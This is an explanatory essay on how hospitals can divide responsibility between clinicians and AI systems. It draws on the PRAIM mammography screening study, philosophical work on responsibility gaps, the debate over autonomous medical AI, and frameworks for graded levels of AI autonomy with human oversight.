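# How to divide responsibility between clinicians and AI systems while keeping human judgement and cost savings

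## The problem and the kinds of responsibility involved

Hospitals and screening programmes use artificial intelligence (AI) to read medical images, flag patients at risk, suggest treatments and draft notes. Each use raises the questions of which steps a clinician must perform or approve, which steps the software may carry out alone, and who is responsible for the result. These questions are economic as well as ethical and legal, because hospitals often buy these systems to save clinicians' time, and a clinician who rechecks all the output saves very little time.

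In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read every woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). If either sees something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to call her back. In the PRAIM study, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women through this programme (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). For 260,739 of the women, at least one radiologist used software made by Vara, which employs some of the researchers. The software tags the least suspicious examinations as "normal" and shows an alert when a radiologist is about to pass an examination that the model scores as highly suspicious. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, without recalling a larger share of women.

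Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged normal and 30 seconds on one with no tag, but every normal tag still needed their confirmation. In the AI group, 154,891 examinations carried the tag, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them. At the mean reading time of 39 seconds, reading each of these examinations once takes roughly 1,680 hours, or 84 hours for each cancer found, and the German programme requires two readings of each. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the reading workload would have fallen by 56.7% and the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's, compared with 17.6% when radiologists did read them.

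The human check may have found so little because it was so quick, which would weaken the apparently strong case for dropping it. The software also scored the control group's examinations, but radiologists reported those in other viewing programs, which did not display its results. Radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 control examinations that the software classified as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 in the AI group. This difference is consistent with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own assessment or the evidence should have led to a different conclusion. But it may well have another cause, because the counts are tiny and radiologists chose when to use the software, sometimes after seeing in its worklist whether an examination carried the tag. Nobody yet knows how many cancers both the software and the radiologists missed,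 because finding out takes two to three years of follow-up.

So thorough review uses up the time the software saves, and quick review may catch nothing. Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) quotes Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, as saying that detection and triage algorithms can even slow down radiologists, who then have to track down every detection and work out which ones are false. But the possible savings are large. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* cites studies in which AI could pick out up to half of screening mammograms, and up to 40% of outpatient radiographs, as almost certainly normal and in no need of human review.

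### Four meanings of "responsibility"

Suppose one of the tagged examinations contains a tumour. A radiologist confirms the examination as normal in 16 seconds, and the woman learns of her cancer a year later. The question "Who was responsible?" could then mean at least four things.

It could mean who did the task. The software classified the images, and the radiologists looked at them and submitted the reports.

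It could mean who oversaw the task, meaning who had the job of checking that others did it properly and the power to step in. The radiologist oversaw the software in this case. Vara monitored the software's predictions across all the sites, and in some readings a third radiologist supervised the other two.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences, whether or not a court is involved. The woman would expect an explanation from the radiologist and the screening unit. They could describe what they did, but they probably couldn't explain why the model gave her images a low score.

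Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm, and it can fall on people who never saw the images. *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) describes how liability works in German hospitals. The head physician is legally responsible for the department, the hospital's management is responsible for staff and equipment, and a patient can sue the attending physician personally for malpractice. Depending on the contracts, one or all of them may be liable for a bad outcome.

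Other papers divide responsibility slightly differently. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, for example, separates professional, ethical, organisational, regulatory and legal responsibility. Keeping the kinds distinct matters more than their exact number, because a change in one does not automatically change the others. A hospital can hand the task of sorting mammograms to software by changing a setting, but it cannot hand over accountability in the same way, because software cannot answer to the patient or lose a medical licence. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review of AI in hospitals, concludes that people frequently conflate these kinds of responsibility. In one study it cites to show the consequences, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in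 the lung), yet it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed diagnoses.

Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, distinguish prospective responsibility, a duty that someone holds in advance, from retrospective responsibility, which is accountability for what has already happened. For example, a doctor has a prospective duty of care, and a hearing on whether the doctor met that duty concerns retrospective responsibility. They set two conditions for retrospective responsibility: the person acted voluntarily and could have done otherwise, and the consequences were reasonably foreseeable.

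A hospital policy that makes the radiologist responsible for every report assigns a duty in advance, but it does not settle whether blaming her for an error would be fair. The radiologist in the example could foresee that a few tagged examinations would contain cancer, but not which ones. She could have looked for longer, unless her worklist left her no time. Smith and colleagues describe how a clinician's freedom can shrink without anyone giving an order: a national body endorses a system, the hospital buys it, the clinician's insurer expects her to use it, and the patient asks for it. They call a clinician in this position a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for the software's errors and so protects the company that built it. A clinician who also bears the legal cost of errors she had little control over is a liability sink.

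### Assistive and autonomous AI

Who holds these responsibilities depends a good deal on whether a clinician reviews the software's output before it affects the patient. AI is assistive if a clinician considers its output before anything is done to the patient, and autonomous if its output takes effect without a clinician approving that particular case. The software in PRAIM was assistive because radiologists read every examination, however briefly. The calculation in which nobody read the tagged examinations describes autonomous AI.

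The same model can be assistive or autonomous, depending on what the hospital does with its output. A hospital can let it act alone on normal examinations while radiologists read all the others. Vara appears to be moving in this direction. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), a short news item, reports that in September 2026 the company obtained European certification for autonomous reports on normal screening examinations, with no direct review by a radiologist.

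Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that the company Oxipit received the first European certification for software that can report chest X-rays by itself when they show no abnormality. British hospitals cannot use it that way, because UK rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign the final report.

A clinician can oversee assistive AI one patient at a time. With autonomous AI, no clinician signs off each result, so oversight has to work on groups of cases. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists could report a random selection of the X-rays that the software had classified as normal. Accountability is harder to settle, because manufacturers' instructions typically make the professional who uses the device responsible for all resulting decisions, which makes little sense when no professional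 took part in them. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible, and others the hospital trust that deployed the software. Nash and colleagues find no established framework for choosing between them.

### A gap, or too many candidates?

Philosophers have debated since 2004 whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for such errors. That year, Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines break the ordinary way of assigning responsibility. Ordinarily, the operator is responsible for what happens if a machine works as its manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Matthias thinks this is fair because responsibility requires control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The manual gives the operator that knowledge.

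A machine that learns does not fit the scheme, because its behaviour comes from examples and, in some designs, goes on changing after the sale. The programmer cannot inspect what a neural network has learned as she could inspect a list of rules, and the operator cannot learn from a manual exactly what the machine will do. The responsibility gap consists of cases where such a machine causes harm without any fault in its construction or use, and no person had enough knowledge and control to be fairly blamed.

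Matthias gives the example of a system that researchers built to look for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. They had tuned it to almost never miss a cancer, which meant that it would wrongly diagnose some healthy people with cancer. To settle who is responsible for those false alarms, Matthias considers having an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He dismisses this in a footnote because, if every machine could have a human expert to control it, "nobody would need the machine in the first place." The original argument thus already included the conflict between human review and savings.

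Parts of that argument apply less well to the mammography software. Vara updated its models three times during PRAIM but never used data from the study to do so, so the software was not changing itself as it worked. It is still opaque, because nobody can say in advance which "normal" tags are wrong, but researchers can estimate how many are. Matthias does not accept this as an answer, because statistics cannot guarantee against errors. That seems too strict for medicine. Doctors prescribe drugs knowing that some patients will suffer side effects, and they can still answer for the decision to prescribe. Similarly, someone who introduces software with a known rate of missed cancers can answer for accepting that rate, even if no one could have prevented a particular miss.

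*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes replies to Matthias as ranging from those of "fatalists", who think that nothing can close the gap, to those of "deflationists", who think that existing institutions can absorb the uncertainty. One proposal between these positions, which the philosopher John Danaher calls responsibilisation, is that people should openly accept responsibility for a hard choice instead of passing it along. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* describes Lang and colleagues' version for healthcare, in which the main stakeholders accept responsibility together.

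Bleher and Braun argue instead that the typical problem with clinical AI is that several parties could be responsible, which they call diffusion. Their example is a "digital tumour board", a neural network trained on doctors' past decisions to score treatments for breast cancer. Suppose that it recommends surgery, the clinician follows the recommendation, and the patient, for whom surgery was risky, is seriously harmed. The developer, the software company, the hospital and the clinician all contributed, and responsibility may fall differently depending on whether it means causing the harm, being morally at fault or having to pay. Diffusion can itself do harm when each party waits for another to act, as bystanders in a crowd can. On this account a responsibility gap is not inevitable, but it results when nobody manages the diffusion.

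The two diagnoses lead to different remedies. If no one can be held responsible, society has to bear the loss collectively, for instance through insurance, or stop using the machines. If there are too many candidates, they can agree beforehand on who answers for what. The mammography case looks more like diffusion, because each party controlled something. Vara set the threshold at which the software would tag about 60% of examinations as normal, the screening sites adopted the software, and the radiologists decided when to use it and how long to look.

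Still, Bleher and Braun's diagnosis does not resolve Matthias's worry about the injustice of blaming people for what they could not control. An organisation can formally end the diffusion of responsibility by naming the radiologist as responsible, but she would have no more control over the threshold than before, so blaming her would still be unjust. An agreed division has to assign each duty to a party with the knowledge and power to carry it out.

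### What a good division has to achieve

A model of this kind is normative: it concerns how people ought to divide responsibility, rather than what hospitals do now or what the law already requires. In *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026) propose spreading accountability across developers, the organisations that deploy AI, and clinicians, and state explicitly that this is a normative proposal rather than settled European law. Evidence still counts for or against a normative model. If radiologists cannot catch the software's errors in 16 seconds, a model that relies on them to do so is a bad one.

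A good division of responsibility must pass three tests. The first is that clinicians perform the human steps that matter, which a signature alone does not prove. Madeira and colleagues warn that formal oversight does not guarantee independent judgement, and that professionals can remain formally responsible while deferring to the AI system in practice. A step passes this test only if the clinician has the time, information and authority to change the outcome.

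Keeping the cost savings also matters, and estimates of them must count all the work involved. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that working with AI often creates tasks that simple measures of speed leave out. Clinicians have to verify outputs, deal with false alarms, decide what to do when they disagree with the software's output, and document their reasons. This extra work can cancel out the savings a department makes from reading each image faster.

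The remaining test is whether the people involved have good reason to trust the arrangement, not just whether they do. Strong and colleagues argue that designers should aim for calibrated trust, which means that people rely on a system as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants. Only 57 of their 140 studies measured trust, mostly by asking people about it, and just six checked whether it was calibrated. Patients also need to know who will answer to them if something goes wrong, and clinicians need some assurance that they will not be blamed for errors they could not have caught.

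An arrangement can easily pass one test by failing another. If two radiologists read every tagged mammogram as slowly as an untagged one, the human review is real, but most of the saving is lost. If they confirm each one in a few seconds, some of the saving remains, but they may no longer be exercising judgement. If nobody reads them, the saving is largest, but the arrangement passes the first test only if reading low-risk mammograms is not a step that matters. Radiologists found cancers in the tagged examinations of 20 women, which is a reason to want a careful argument that this step does not matter.

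## Which decisions need a clinician

A required human intervention is a step that a clinician must perform or approve for ethical, safety or legal reasons. Reading a mammogram that software has already classified as normal may or may not be one. People who defend such steps usually give at least one of five reasons: the decision depends on what the patient values, the medical record lacks relevant facts, a mistake would be serious or irreversible, someone has to be accountable for the outcome, or the patient wants to deal with a person. Only some of these reasons would no longer apply if AI became accurate enough. Even a good reason to involve a clinician in a patient's care may not justify having one check every AI output.

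Professional bodies tend to describe the doctor's role more generally. In August 2026, the American Medical Association published *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, a framework it developed with the Digital Medicine Society. The framework lists five enduring responsibilities of physicians: keeping patients' trust through human connection, using and encouraging good clinical judgement, guiding how medical practice changes, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and strengthening the profession, which includes training future doctors.

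Guiding change, overseeing technology and training new doctors are jobs for the whole profession, and doctors can do much of that work without looking at any particular patient's scan. Human connection and clinical judgement have to happen within a patient's care, but the framework doesn't specify at which steps. Its stated aim is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today", and it gives physicians a central role in working out which responsibilities should stay with them. The framework is compatible with a good deal of autonomous AI. John Whyte, the association's chief executive, is stricter in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), where he says that physicians "have to be in the loop".

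### The case for AI alone

In the same week, the medical journal *JAMA* published the opposite view. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, his University of Pennsylvania colleague Abe Baker-Butler, and Neal and Vinod Khosla argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care in cognitive tasks than physicians do, whether or not the physicians use AI. They name five such tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. They expect AI to be ready to do some of this work on its own by 2030.

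Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes several of the studies behind this claim. In 159 simulated consultations, physician judges favourably rated how Google's AMIE system elicited patients' complaints 97% of the time, compared with 50% for human doctors. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of the subset they assessed. In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

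Emanuel and colleagues think a supervising doctor would make such a system less safe. They cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that adding a human to an AI system that was already better than humans made the results worse. Emanuel explained to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that the better the AI gets, the more likely a doctor who corrects it is to be wrong.

Suppose that an AI system makes 10,000 recommendations and 9,990 are right. A doctor reviews them all, catches half of the errors, and wrongly overrules 1% of the correct recommendations. The doctor has removed 5 errors and added about 100. As the system improves, the doctor has fewer errors to catch but at least as many correct recommendations to wrongly overrule. Emanuel and colleagues also expect doctors to get worse at reviewing, because people lose skills they stop practising.

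Two of the four have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online clinic that treats patients with AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Curai does not yet work the way the article predicts. It keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. The oncologist Vinay Prasad doesn't think the conflict of interest sets the article apart, because most essays in *JAMA*, in his view, come from people who profit from what they recommend. Even if he is right, the conflict is a reason to look at how the four chose their evidence.

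Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that they dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Newer models have also replaced the ones in their favourable studies. That matters less, because newer models will probably succeed where older ones did, but we can infer little about them from older models' failures.

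Most of the published replies criticise the evidence on other grounds. The cardiologist Eric Topol commented that the studies did not test real-world medicine, so the claim "remains unproven". Ranji says in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that decades of attempts to improve healthcare quality taught hospitals that doing better on a measurable process need not make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The trial supports his point, but it doesn't show how AI would have done alone, because the AI advised clinicians.

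In *AI doesn't know you, but a good physician does* (The Blaze, 2026), an internist objects that none of the studies was a double-blind, placebo-controlled trial with hard clinical end points. That standard is strange for software, since it's hard to see what a placebo would be. But the broader complaint is fair, and Emanuel largely accepts it. He told Southwick that few studies have taken place in real clinics, partly because nobody has settled how to regulate autonomous AI, who is liable for it, or how to pay for it.

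Some of the favourable evidence comes from real cases rather than simulations. In an April 2026 study in *Science*, also summarised by epocrates, Brodeur and colleagues gave a language model the written information from 76 emergency department cases. At initial triage, the model identified the correct diagnosis or a close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for attending physicians. But the model worked only from text, and the researchers call for prospective trials.

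The prediction may well come true, but it does not yet justify removing clinicians from these tasks. It also doesn't cover the mammograms. According to epocrates, Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. All of these replies would no longer be convincing if good trials favoured AI, so it matters which reasons for involving a clinician would still hold.

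### Values, missing facts and irreversible harm

Some decisions have no correct answer until someone knows what the patient cares about. *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Gundersen and Bærøe, 2022) derives four duties for doctors from the ideal of shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose a treatment together in line with the patient's values. Doctors must understand how a patient's condition bears on the possible treatments, have grounds to trust the evidence they use, understand the trade-offs between benefits and harms, and explain all this clearly enough that the patient can take part. Some patients, for example, would accept burdensome side effects for a few more months of life, and others would not. A better AI system could predict the months and the side effects more precisely, but the patient would still have to decide whether the extra time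 was worth the side effects.

This argument shows that the patient has to decide, but it doesn't quite show that a clinician has to be there, because software could also ask patients about their priorities and explain their options. Gundersen and Bærøe worry that values can become fixed in an AI system's design, which would deprive patients of choices. For instance, a system designed only to maximise survival time would recommend the harsher treatment to everyone. For now, a clinician seems the best safeguard against this. But patients need that safeguard only when their options differ in ways they might care about, so they don't need it for a task like measuring a tumour.

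Other value judgements apply to a whole group of patients at once. Setting the threshold at which Vara's software tags a mammogram as normal means weighing missed cancers against reading time, and nobody asks each woman where she would set it. People must make and defend that choice, but they don't have to repeat it for every examination.

Gundersen and Bærøe's requirement that doctors fully understand how an AI system classified an X-ray is probably too strict, like Matthias's demand for a guarantee against errors, because doctors can act on a blood test if they know how often it is wrong. Gundersen and Bærøe think that doctors who lack this understanding cannot properly assess the risks for the patient. If that were right, clinicians would have to scrutinise almost every output.

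Missing facts are a different problem, which better AI could do more to solve. The internist Rajiva Gupta points out in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* that automating diagnosis cannot settle whether a treatment is affordable or tolerable for the patient. Such facts are often missing from the record because nobody asked. AMIE was better than doctors at asking, at least in simulations, but real patients may be harder to interview. Whyte cites a February 2026 study, described in TecnoAndroid, in which most patients could not communicate effectively with language models.

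An AI system that lacks a crucial fact may also give a confident answer without any sign that something is missing. This is a reason to have a person, who could often be a nurse, talk to the patient and examine them where necessary before the AI makes its recommendation. Once the facts are in the record, though, the risk of missing information is not a reason for a doctor to repeat the AI's work.

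How serious a mistake could be also matters. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States who develop, introduce or use AI in healthcare. One of them, a professor of medicine, distinguished between outpatient primary care, where a moderate error rate might be tolerable because doctors can correct mistakes at follow-up visits, and the emergency room, where decisions are often irreversible. This is only one person's view, but it sensibly explains why the same error rate can be acceptable in one setting and not in another.

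But a grave risk justifies a human check only if the check reduces the risk. In the invented example above, the doctor removed 5 errors and added about 100, so the review was worthwhile only if each missed error would have done at least 20 times as much harm as each mistaken override. That is plausible in some cases, such as when the AI recommends removing an organ and the doctor can only postpone the operation for a second opinion. A mistaken override then usually causes a short delay, while a missed error means the patient loses an organ unnecessarily. But if the AI recommends urgent treatment for a stroke, a mistaken override could do as much harm as any error the doctor prevents. Grave risk is therefore a reason to have a clinician check the AI's decision just before an irreversible step, when a pause would do little harm. This reason gets weaker as AI improves, because there are fewer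 errors for the clinician to catch.

### Who answers for the outcome

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argue for a role for clinicians that doesn't depend on their being more accurate than AI. Their commentary appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026, and UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes the argument. Parsons reports no financial interest, and Rodman has done unrelated work for Google. They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosing written cases, but argue that managing a patient's care is a different kind of task.

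Parsons and Rodman argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. In their view, guidelines offer limited help because they rest on trials of selected populations, and real patients often have several illnesses, difficult circumstances, or goals that the trials did not measure. Good doctors therefore often depart from the technically correct answer, and someone must be accountable when they do. Software can improve the information behind the decision, but it faces no consequences if the decision turns out badly. They conclude that the clinician must remain the one who accepts the risk and takes responsibility for the outcome, however accurate AI becomes.

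More accurate AI would not remove this reason, and Emanuel and colleagues have no reply to it. Emanuel lists several problems that hospitals must solve before they can use autonomous AI widely, including who will be responsible for its mistakes.

It is less clear that the person who answers for a decision must be a clinician who considered the individual case. A screening unit's medical director, for instance, could answer for the software's error rate without having seen any of the images. Parsons and Rodman would presumably reply that someone who expects to face the patient again weighs the options differently. That is plausible when the options are open, as they often are in choosing a treatment, but much less so for a tag on a mammogram, where the radiologist may never meet the woman and has no preferences of hers to weigh. Having a stake can also distort a decision, since doctors who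 fear blame may order tests mainly to protect themselves.

Parsons and Rodman argue that "ownership is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision". A radiologist who confirms a "normal" tag in a few seconds may well not meet this condition. Their argument therefore supports giving clinicians fewer decisions, with enough time for each.

*Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) proposes a more demanding arrangement, in which a physician critically assesses the AI's output and then endorses or overrides it before anyone acts on it. The paper treats the physician and the AI as a single responsible unit. It doesn't show that physicians could keep up this level of scrutiny over thousands of routine outputs.

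### Patients who want a person

Whyte asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Many people would not, but they care about who keeps them company and explains things as well as who makes the decision. Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees with Emanuel and colleagues that humans sometimes make the AI's results worse. But TecnoAndroid reports that he also compares doctors to doormen. People expected automatic doors to replace doormen, but doormen also did many other things, such as taking in parcels and listening to complaints. Wachter thinks patients will likewise still need someone to break bad news and guide them to a choice.

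Prasad accepts that patients need comfort but doubts that it must come from a specialist. He guesses that an oncologist spends about 5% of the week on long end-of-life conversations, and suggests that a palliative care doctor or an oncology nurse could often have them instead. Some patients may not need a person for this at all. The physician and ethicist John Lantos writes that when he was a patient, his doctors excelled at high-tech interventions, but chatbots were better at helping him understand what was going on. *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (Kolata, 2026) describes a Stanford internist who rehearses difficult conversations with a chatbot before he talks to dying patients, because the chatbot is so good at finding ways to talk to them.

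These opinions and anecdotes differ, as one would expect of preferences. It would be wrong to impose a machine on people who want a doctor, but odd to make everyone see a doctor because some people want to. The natural arrangement is to let patients ask for a person at any point, and to offer one unprompted when the news is bad. Better AI might lead fewer people to accept the offer, but it wouldn't be a reason to withdraw it. The offer also has to be affordable. Gupta warns India against creating AI-only care for people who can't pay for a doctor, who would then have no choice.

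### Where the two sides differ

The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest because they mostly discuss different steps. Emanuel and colleagues discuss cognitive tasks that a study can score, while Parsons and Rodman discuss decisions in which the right choice depends on the patient. Even a perfectly accurate system would not settle those decisions, because they involve questions of value. But a physician does not have to reread a scan just because the treatment it led to raises such a question.

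The two views do conflict over treatment. Emanuel and colleagues think AI excels at five tasks, including prescribing in line with guidelines. If researchers count agreement with the guideline as success, doctors will score worse for departing from it at a patient's request, which Parsons and Rodman consider good medicine. Doctors also depart from guidelines out of habit or ignorance, and they should score worse for that. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to record what the patients wanted.

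Questions of value and ownership matter little for the mammograms tagged as normal, so the case for a human reader depends almost entirely on accuracy. Missing a cancer is grave, while a mistaken override usually leads to a recall for further tests, so a reader who catches even a few cancers might justify some unnecessary recalls. Whether reading all of these examinations is the best way to catch those cancers is an empirical question.

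### An example: starting a blood thinner

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that allows clots to form in the heart. A clot can travel to the brain and cause a stroke. Anticoagulants (blood thinners) reduce the risk of stroke but increase the risk of serious bleeding. Doctors estimate the risk of stroke with a score that adds points for age, high blood pressure, diabetes, an earlier stroke and other factors, and guidelines recommend treatment above a certain score.

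Suppose two patients have the same score and the same risk of bleeding. One nursed her husband after a disabling stroke and would accept almost any risk of bleeding to avoid having a stroke herself. The other is more afraid of a serious bleed and doesn't want to take another medicine every day. The guideline gives them the same recommendation, but they could reasonably make different choices. The table applies the five reasons to each step of their care.

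| Step | Does it need a clinician? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing atrial fibrillation from a heart tracing | Yes, for now | The diagnosis can lead to years of treatment, and AI is not yet reliably better here. Better AI could remove this need. |
| Collecting the history, medicines and blood results | Only if information is missing or contradictory | Software can ask questions and retrieve results, but some patients need a person to ask or examine them. |
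| Calculating the stroke score | No | The calculation is simple addition and involves no judgement. |
| Checking for interactions, kidney problems and bleeding risks | Only in unusual cases | Rules cover common combinations, but a patient with several illnesses may not fit them. |
| Deciding whether to start | Yes | The choice depends on the patient's values, both possible harms are grave, and someone must answer for it. |
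| Choosing the dose | No separate approval within agreed limits | Once doctor and patient have decided, the dose mostly follows from measurable facts such as kidney function. |
| Explaining how to take the medicine | No, but a person should be available | Some patients will prefer to ask a nurse, pharmacist or doctor. |
| Sending reminders and checking routine blood tests | No | These tasks are repetitive, and later checks can correct most mistakes. |
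| Responding to bleeding, a bad fall or planned surgery | Yes | The balance of risks has changed, and a mistake could be irreversible. |

The table includes the diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the form that comes and goes, because of a concession in the *JAMA* article. According to Medical Economics, the article acknowledges that physicians alone matched or exceeded AI in a few recent studies, including at this diagnosis. The need for a clinician here depends on accuracy, so it could disappear after a few good trials.

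US regulators have already allowed software to set doses within limits. In 2025 the Food and Drug Administration cleared UpDoc, which, as Gupta describes, tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system can withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help. Software that doses blood thinners would need its own evidence, because a wrong dose causes different harms from a wrong dose of insulin. Even with that evidence, the law may require a prescriber's signature.

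The two sides would still disagree about the decision whether to start treatment. A supporter of Emanuel and colleagues could say that an AI system should explain the options, ask the patient what matters most and record the choice, since it may well do this better than a rushed doctor. A trial could test much of that claim by measuring how well patients understood their options and whether they later regretted their choices. But if the patient who declined treatment then had a stroke, her family could reasonably ask who had judged that she understood the risk, and a person would have to be able to answer. A doctor could do so if they had talked the decision over with her rather than only clicking "approve", even if software had prepared every number they discussed.

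## Deciding how far the AI may act without approval

A hospital that uses software to calculate the dose of a blood thinner must also decide what the software may do with the result. The software could show the doctor the dose, fill in a prescription for the doctor to release, or send the prescription to the pharmacy itself. The calculation is the same each time, but someone is much more likely to notice a mistake when the software only shows the dose than when it sends the prescription.

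*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) sorts such arrangements into five levels. It is a viewpoint article, so it offers a proposal, not experimental results. The table uses the article's names for the levels, but the examples are invented.

| Level | Name | What software might do about a dose |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Show the patient's kidney results and the dosing guideline |
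| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend a dose |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Fill in a prescription that a doctor must approve before it goes out |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Send the prescription itself if the patient and the dose fall within set limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manage the treatment for months and adapt it as the patient's condition changes |

AI at levels A0 to A2 is assistive, and AI at A3 and A4 is autonomous. The level depends mainly on whether the software can carry out an action and whether a person authorises each case. Liu and Liu also describe how strongly the output influences the decision, how long the software's actions continue, and how far its scope can change, but these features don't determine the level.

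One of the two most important steps is from A1 to A2, where the software starts preparing actions that are ready to carry out. At A1, nothing happens unless the doctor writes a prescription, so she has to think at least briefly about the drug, the dose and the patient. At A2, approving the prepared prescription takes one click, which is less work than changing it. Liu and Liu require the approval at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A doctor who releases 40 prepared prescriptions in a minute probably doesn't meet that requirement, and her hospital is then running something close to A3 without having decided to.

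Moving from A2 to A3 gives the software delegated authority, meaning it may act without anyone approving each case at the time. Limits that people set beforehand and checks they make afterwards then protect patients. Good results at A2 don't show that A3 is safe, because doctors may have been correcting the software's mistakes.

### Why a product has no single level

Liu and Liu assign a level to each combination of task and action in the workflow where the software is used, not to the product as a whole. One product might recommend whether to start a blood thinner (A1), prepare the first prescription (A2) and send later renewals by itself (A3). Labelling the whole product A3 would exaggerate its authority over the first decision, while labelling it A1 would obscure the fact that it sends renewals by itself.

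*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also allows autonomy to vary within one system, and points out that very capable software can have little authority if a clinician must approve everything it does. That scale has six levels and Liu and Liu's has five, so a level number means little without the name of its scale. Neither scale treats more autonomy as better, and Liu and Liu think A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks.

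*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes dividing authority even more finely, with the AI acting alone on some patients' cases and supporting clinicians on the rest.

### Recording and justifying the permission

Liu and Liu propose that hospitals keep two documents. One is an automation scope of practice, which records what the software may do and under which conditions, much as a nurse's scope of practice defines what the nurse may do without a doctor. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes how a hospital could write this document. Staff would divide the workflow into small tasks, such as summarising a record or reviewing medicines, and assign each task to one of four tiers according to its risk, its urgency, how easily someone can verify the output, and how much it depends on a physician's judgement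 of the patient's circumstances.

Staff then look for reasons to review the task more closely, including severe or irreversible harm, conflicting information, and a risk of treating some groups unfairly. Finally, they decide who may act on the output, who supervises, and when a case needs a second review. Tier 0 tasks, which stay with physicians, include high-stakes decisions about diagnosis or treatment and tasks whose output is hard to verify.

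The other document is an autonomy safety case. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Liu and Liu's version links the software's authority to evidence from the place that uses it, and lists the risks that remain. For software that renews prescriptions for blood pressure tablets, the evidence might be its error rate among the clinic's own patients, and a remaining risk might be that patients forget to mention a new medicine.

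These documents seem sensible, but Liu and Liu have tested neither. They apply their scheme to existing systems and hypothetical scenarios. These examples show how to classify an action but, as they acknowledge, don't establish that delegating it is safe. They call for independent research into whether different people would assign an action the same level, whether the scheme is feasible, how much work it creates, and how it affects care.

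The American Medical Association (AMA) published a simpler framework on 13 October 2026, for "agentic" AI that performs clinical functions. Kallur, who co-wrote a summary for the National Law Review, describes its four topics:

- **Function:** what the AI does, for which patients and in what setting.
- **Evidence and risk:** what shows that the AI can do this, and what happens if it fails. The review should be stricter where failure would do more harm.
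- **Authority and oversight:** what the AI may do, under which conditions, and which people or institutions oversee it.
- **Accountability:** who is responsible for the risks and outcomes, given each party's authority, control, knowledge and ability to prevent harm. The association also examines this in a separate report, *AI and the Practice of Medicine*.

The central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Clinics should therefore keep reviewing the evidence and how much authority the AI has. They can widen that authority when the evidence supports it, and withdraw it when performance falls or the technology changes.

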